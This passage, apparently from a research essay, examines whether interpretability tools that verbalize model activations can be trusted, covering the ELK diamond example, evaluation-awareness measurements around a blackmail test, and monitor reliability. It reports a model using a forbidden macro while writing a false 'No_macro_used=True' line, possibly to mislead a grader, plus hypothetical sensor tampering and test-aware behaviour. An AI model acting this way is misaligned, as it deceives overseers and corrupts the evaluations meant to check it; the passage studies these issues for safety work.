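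| Ask about something the text does not reveal | Text inversion | The translator's own knowledge |

Shuffling activations is the easiest of these to run, since it needs no new training. If an oracle outputs "10" for every arithmetic problem, it will also output "10" when it receives the activations from a different problem, which shows that its answer doesn't depend on the activations. But a verbalizer that only recovers the input passes this test easily, because its answers change with the text. A stricter version changes the earlier text but keeps the words the same where the activations are measured, as in the test with missing information. Bauer and colleagues include such a test in their benchmark, and the improved oracles do noticeably better on it. Even then, an activation can contain traces of the earlier text, so a change in the answer shows that the oracle used the activation but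 not that it recovered anything a reader of the whole transcript would miss.

The text-only comparison depends heavily on the choice of reader. On the task of guessing a writer's first language, an NLA looks valuable compared with Qwen3-8B but unnecessary compared with Opus 4.8. The weaker reader is the right comparison for testing whether the descriptions contain anything the target model itself couldn't report. An auditor deciding whether to use an NLA at all should compare it with the strongest reader available.

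Researchers learn the most from mismatched knowledge when they test it in both directions. They can give facts only to the target model, to measure what the translator can read from the activations, or only to the translator, to measure how much it makes up. Li and colleagues' verbalizer failed both tests. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles passed the first to a limited extent, but the second would also be worth running, because an oracle can read some facts from the activations and still fill in others from memory.

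The secret-word tests combine several of these controls, since the word is missing from the text, only the target model was trained to hide it, and a wrong answer is easy to recognize. This is possible because researchers planted the word. In an unaltered model, nobody knows the answers to most questions that can't be answered from the text.

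## Whether claims that nobody can check should be believed

With an unaltered model, researchers can label only the easy cases, and they have to hope that a translator that gets those right also gets the rest right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this hope may fail. They had no particular interpretability tool in mind, but an auditor who reads a verbalizer's output faces the same problem.

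### The diamond and the two reporters

Their example is an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

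The model that makes the predictions must in some sense have the missing information. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because someone will tamper with the camera, its calculation must include the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares this calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

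Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the prediction model and the human each reason with their own network of linked variables. A direct translator converts the values of the model's variables into values of the human's. For example, if the model recorded what is at every point in space, the translator would find the diamond's coordinates and convert them into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

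When people can tell what happened, both reporters, the translator and the simulator, give the right answer. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and they are asked whether it is there, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. People label only the cases they understand, so the training data can't reveal this difference. Christiano and colleagues don't think it is obvious which of the two reporters training would produce. Any labelling mistakes would favor the simulator, since it reproduces them. More cameras might help in practice, but they wanted a method that works even against plans sophisticated enough to fool every sensor.

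The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. Two worlds could produce identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and stolen it in the other. The simulator has to give the same answers in both, so it could not earn a reward for telling them apart. But a reporter can tell two worlds apart and still describe both wrongly, like the invented translator that always swapped "adult" and "minor".

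A verbalizer could behave much like the human simulator, recovering the gist of the transcript from the activations and then writing what a sensible reader would suppose the model was thinking. The warm start for NLAs comes close to teaching this directly. Reconstruction training weakens the incentive to guess this way but doesn't remove it, because a plausible guess about the model's thoughts also helps to identify the text.

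Auditors also often ask harder questions than the one about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a fact about the outside world and left aside what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is lying. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be on a pedestal, but it is much less clear what would make it true that a model believes something.

### Evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to establish one of these harder claims, that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects that it is being tested for safety but doesn't mention it. This matters because a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use.

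One of Anthropic's tests measures whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decides against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. However, an NLA description of its activations includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A reader of the transcript might well think the same, so the description alone doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 had this suspicion or the NLA added it.

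To measure such suspicion across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one and had a language model grade whether each description referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. "This is a safety evaluation context" qualified, but "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" did not, because it only describes the format of the task. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's grades matched theirs on 97%.

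They could not look up what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure moved as expected.

Researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from deployment. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the researchers took this 4% as a rough noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives some of the individual rates: 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

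They computed steering vectors by contrasting a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't. They added these vectors at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they steered toward awareness and fell when they steered away from it, including on two exam-style benchmarks where the model never voiced suspicion.

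Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a casual request from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

The comparison with real use is the most impressive of these results, but its numbers are less precise than they look. With only 50 transcripts, an observed 4% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the 5% line is rough. The rule that one description in 50 is enough also magnifies small differences. If a fraction p of a model's tokens produced such descriptions, independently of one another, the measure would flag a transcript with probability

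1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

The 4% for Claude Code then corresponds to about 0.08% of tokens, and the 26% for SWE-bench Verified to about 0.6%, or one description in 170. Real mentions probably cluster, which would change these figures, but only a small minority of descriptions produce the result either way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the measure is relative and recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, and they call the choice of one description in 50 arbitrary.

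The NLA measure also failed on the blackmail test, the one place where something close to a known answer was available. The model's responses stated suspicion more often than the measure detected it. The researchers point out that they sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, so they could easily miss the passage where the suspicion appears. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because even tokens right next to the model's statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. If the NLA can miss a suspicion while the model is writing it down, a low reading elsewhere is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

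### A belief, or a reaction to artificial prompts

Šekrst and Geld accept that the three checks reveal some state that differs between tests and real use, but deny that the checks show it is a belief. A state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would be more active in evaluations, respond to steering, and fade as prompts became more realistic. The verbalizer might have learned to describe that state as suspicion of a test because that is how people would usually describe it.

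The objection applies fully to two of the checks. Evaluation prompts look more artificial than real ones, and the realism edits are designed to reduce that artificiality. For instance, the edit to the chemistry problem removed the exam format and added a real-life reason for asking.

This objection has less force against the steering result. The steering vectors came from an explicit statement about testing, so they should carry the idea of a test more than the look of an exam paper. Steering also left the prompt unchanged, so a verbalizer that only inferred its answer from the prompt should not have responded. But this check mainly shows that the NLA mentions testing when researchers add a vector about testing, much as other NLAs mentioned injected concepts. It doesn't settle what the NLA detects without an added vector.

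The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were both conversations about designing evaluations. The model was presumably thinking about evaluations because they were the topic, without believing that it was being evaluated itself. This suggests that, at least some of the time, the measure responds to the idea of an evaluation rather than to the model's belief that it is in one.

A better experiment would separate whether a prompt looks like a test from the evidence that it is one. Suppose a pupil pastes in an exam question word for word, along with a complaint about the teacher and a photo of a half-finished worksheet. The question still looks like a benchmark item, but the prompt now contains good evidence that the user is real. A belief that the model is being tested should therefore weaken, while a state that tracks exam formatting should not. The reverse case would be a prompt that looks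 entirely natural but contains one subtle clue that it was staged.

An auditor doesn't always need to know whether a model's reaction to artificial prompts is a belief that it is being tested. If the reaction makes the model behave better in tests than in real use, the test results are misleading either way. The distinction matters more when the auditor decides what to do next, because more natural prompts would eliminate a reaction to artificiality, but a model that reasons about its situation could find other clues. It matters most for accusations. Saying that the model behaved well because it thought we were watching attributes a strategy to it, unlike saying that it responds differently to exam-style prompts.

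Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in the cases where auditors need it least. Researchers can use steering to test a hypothesis about a planned rhyme, and they could confirm the hypothesis about a model's unexpected use of Russian by finding the faulty training data. There may be no comparable test for hidden objectives and strategic deception in a production model, in which case descriptions of them would remain unconfirmed.

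During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Anyone can read the script and confirm that it contains a macro and that the line is false. The NLA descriptions also presented the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. That explanation is plausible, and the false line makes it more likely, but the script would look the same if the model had written the line as a routine acknowledgment of the instruction, before or after breaking it. An auditor could test part of the claim about purpose by removing any sign of a grader and seeing whether the line still appears.

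### What would justify the word "belief"

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out conditions under which it would be useful to say that a language model believes things. Economists can infer people's beliefs from their bets, or pay them for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect the money and may not be motivated by it, but researchers can inspect and alter its internal states in ways they can't with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which they describe as a mechanism that marks claims as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

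They propose four conditions. Each is a matter of degree, and they argue that current methods which rely on only one of them fail.

On questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers decode from its representation should mostly be true. Otherwise, the decoded content can't help explain why the model performs well. But many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical set of test questions. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected a property that correlated with truth in the original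 statements but not in the negated ones.

The representation should be coherent, which means that it gives the same result for different wordings of a claim and opposite results for a claim and its negation, and that it extends to combinations of claims. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing whether the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gives a probability of 70% to "even" should give 30% to "odd". Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as a representation of "this is true".

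**Uniformity** means that the same representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers couldn't use what they learn from questions with known answers to find out what the model represents as true on other questions. The evidence so far is somewhat unfavorable. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating true from false statements seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

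The model should use the representation as a person would use a belief. Suppose it recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, but recommends a newspaper instead after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. The representation was then probably guiding its advice. This kind of use is harder to test than the use of grammatical information, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave very differently.

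Herrmann and Levinstein developed these conditions for representations of truth in general, but the conditions also help to sort the evidence about whether a model suspects it is being tested. Comparing evaluations with real use tests accuracy, and it has the weakness they identified, because the prompts that are tests are also the ones that look artificial. The exam question with the worksheet would serve the same purpose as the negated sentences.

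The suspicion is coherent only if the model's other states fit it. A model that thinks Kyle is fictional shouldn't also represent him as a real person whom its message could hurt. NLA descriptions are a poor test of this because they often contradict themselves, and a contradiction may come from the verbalizer rather than the model's activations.

The flagged descriptions vary a good deal. One mentions a safety evaluation, another the format of SWE-bench, and another a question in the style of GPQA, a science benchmark. Noticing that a question resembles GPQA means recognizing a familiar type of text. A student could recognize an old exam question without thinking they are currently being tested. The measure may therefore combine several states, only some of which resemble a belief.

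There is some evidence that the model uses its internal representation of being tested. In three alignment evaluations, steering away from this awareness steadily reduced both the NLA measure and the model's own statements of suspicion, as we would expect if the steering had weakened a belief. A more demanding check would be whether the same steering changes how the model treats Kyle. Even that could be inconclusive, because a model that would never blackmail anyone will behave the same whatever it believes about the test.

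By these standards, there is good evidence for a state that distinguishes tests from real use, but not yet enough to show that this state is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets their conditions, and they think it would not be very helpful to talk of belief in that case.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Defenders of verbalizers can reply that people rely on unverifiable reports all the time. If someone says cilantro tastes like soap to them, nobody can check, but we believe it because people are usually reliable about such things. Šekrst and Geld use this example and accept the point. They also agree that faithfulness comes in degrees, and suggest giving a description credit in proportion to how many of its testable predictions come true. But they object that verbalizers don't yet have the track record to justify the same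 trust.

The most obvious source of such a record is claims that auditors can check against the transcript. But as the diamond example suggests, a verbalizer can do well on these claims by guessing from the transcript, as a reader would, so success on them doesn't show that it would also be right about the model's state. Failure is more informative. Šekrst and Geld propose publishing the error rate on checkable claims next to every reconstruction score, and assuming that the error rate on claims about internal processing is at least as high. This assumption is a cautious convention rather than a finding, since, as they admit, nothing guarantees that the two rates are similar.

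Planted secrets are better evidence because they test claims that a reader of the transcript could not easily guess. In the audit of the model with a hidden motive, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors without one. This counts against the view that NLAs only restate the text, but the auditors with an NLA still failed most of the time. Testing a model with a planted motive also doesn't show how often the same procedure would find an equally convincing motive in a model that has none. That false alarm rate is needed to judge how seriously to take a positive result about a production model. Planted motives may also be easier to find than natural ones, since researchers train them in deliberately.

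A claim gains support when methods that would go wrong in different ways agree on it. When Opus 4.6 ignored the faulty calculator, for instance, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had already worked out. A separate analysis, which traced the influence of features through the network to the output, supported this. That analysis doesn't depend on the verbalizer's wording, so the two methods are unlikely to share a mistake.

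Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they would all also agree if the rival explanation were true. The table shows this with invented numbers. It lists three explanations of why a verbalizer mentions tests and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the chance of the observed result under that explanation and rescaling them to total 100%. The last column adds a successful result from the exam-question experiment, assuming that success has an 80% chance if the state is a belief, 20% if it tracks artificial prompts, and 5% if there is no such state.

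| Explanation | At the start | Chance of passing all three checks | After the checks | After the exam-question experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes it is in a test | 30% | 90% | 48% | 80% |
| A state tracks artificial-looking prompts | 30% | 90% | 48% | 20% |
| No state tracks the difference | 40% | 5% | 4% | under 1% |

Passing the three checks makes it considerably more likely that the model holds the belief, but only by ruling out the possibility that there is nothing to detect. The model could still be reacting to artificial prompts, and more checks of this type would leave these two explanations equally likely. An experiment for which they predict different results would do more to tell them apart.

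Auditors could also ask the model afterward whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two reasons to prefer the NLA. The model can reread the whole transcript and reach a conclusion it had not reached while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to add inferences, and that training it to encode the activation fully may make it honest where the target model would not be. The argument about rereading is good, but the one about honesty is weaker because a verbalizer can be wrong without any motive to deceive. They also note that linear probes might pass the same three checks, and a probe has fewer ways to invent an explanation.

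How much evidence a claim needs depends on how it will be used. Šekrst and Geld suggest that a known error rate may be enough when researchers use a description only to decide where to look next. They want a claim about a model's purpose to pass an intervention test before it enters an audit record. They would also print such claims in a separate field and mark them as hypotheses until they pass, because readers can't tell from a fluent paragraph which parts have been tested.

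### How laboratories use these readings

When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, its stated practice for exploratory work was close to this. Its researchers tried to corroborate findings with independent methods "before fully trusting them", and planned to check for unverbalized evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. Wider monitoring looked impractical at the time because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for reading every token of a transcript at around ten thousand tokens.

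By December Anthropic was relying more on tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

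Lindsey considers the problem urgent partly because what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Investigations of real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems, also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A false description could do the most harm in these investigations, because the investigators may have little other evidence.

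Other organizations are similarly cautious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are poorly understood. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had already shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress empirically.

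A monitor can be useful even if many of its individual claims are false, as long as somebody investigates its alarms. The workload can be large, since a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms per million. It is riskier to assume that nothing is wrong because the monitor raised no alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models hold some information that no verbalizer can put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior that someone trained into them. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have read about a tool for turning Claude's thoughts into text will treat its descriptions as testimony, and will take a description that mentions nothing suspicious as proof that nothing is wrong.
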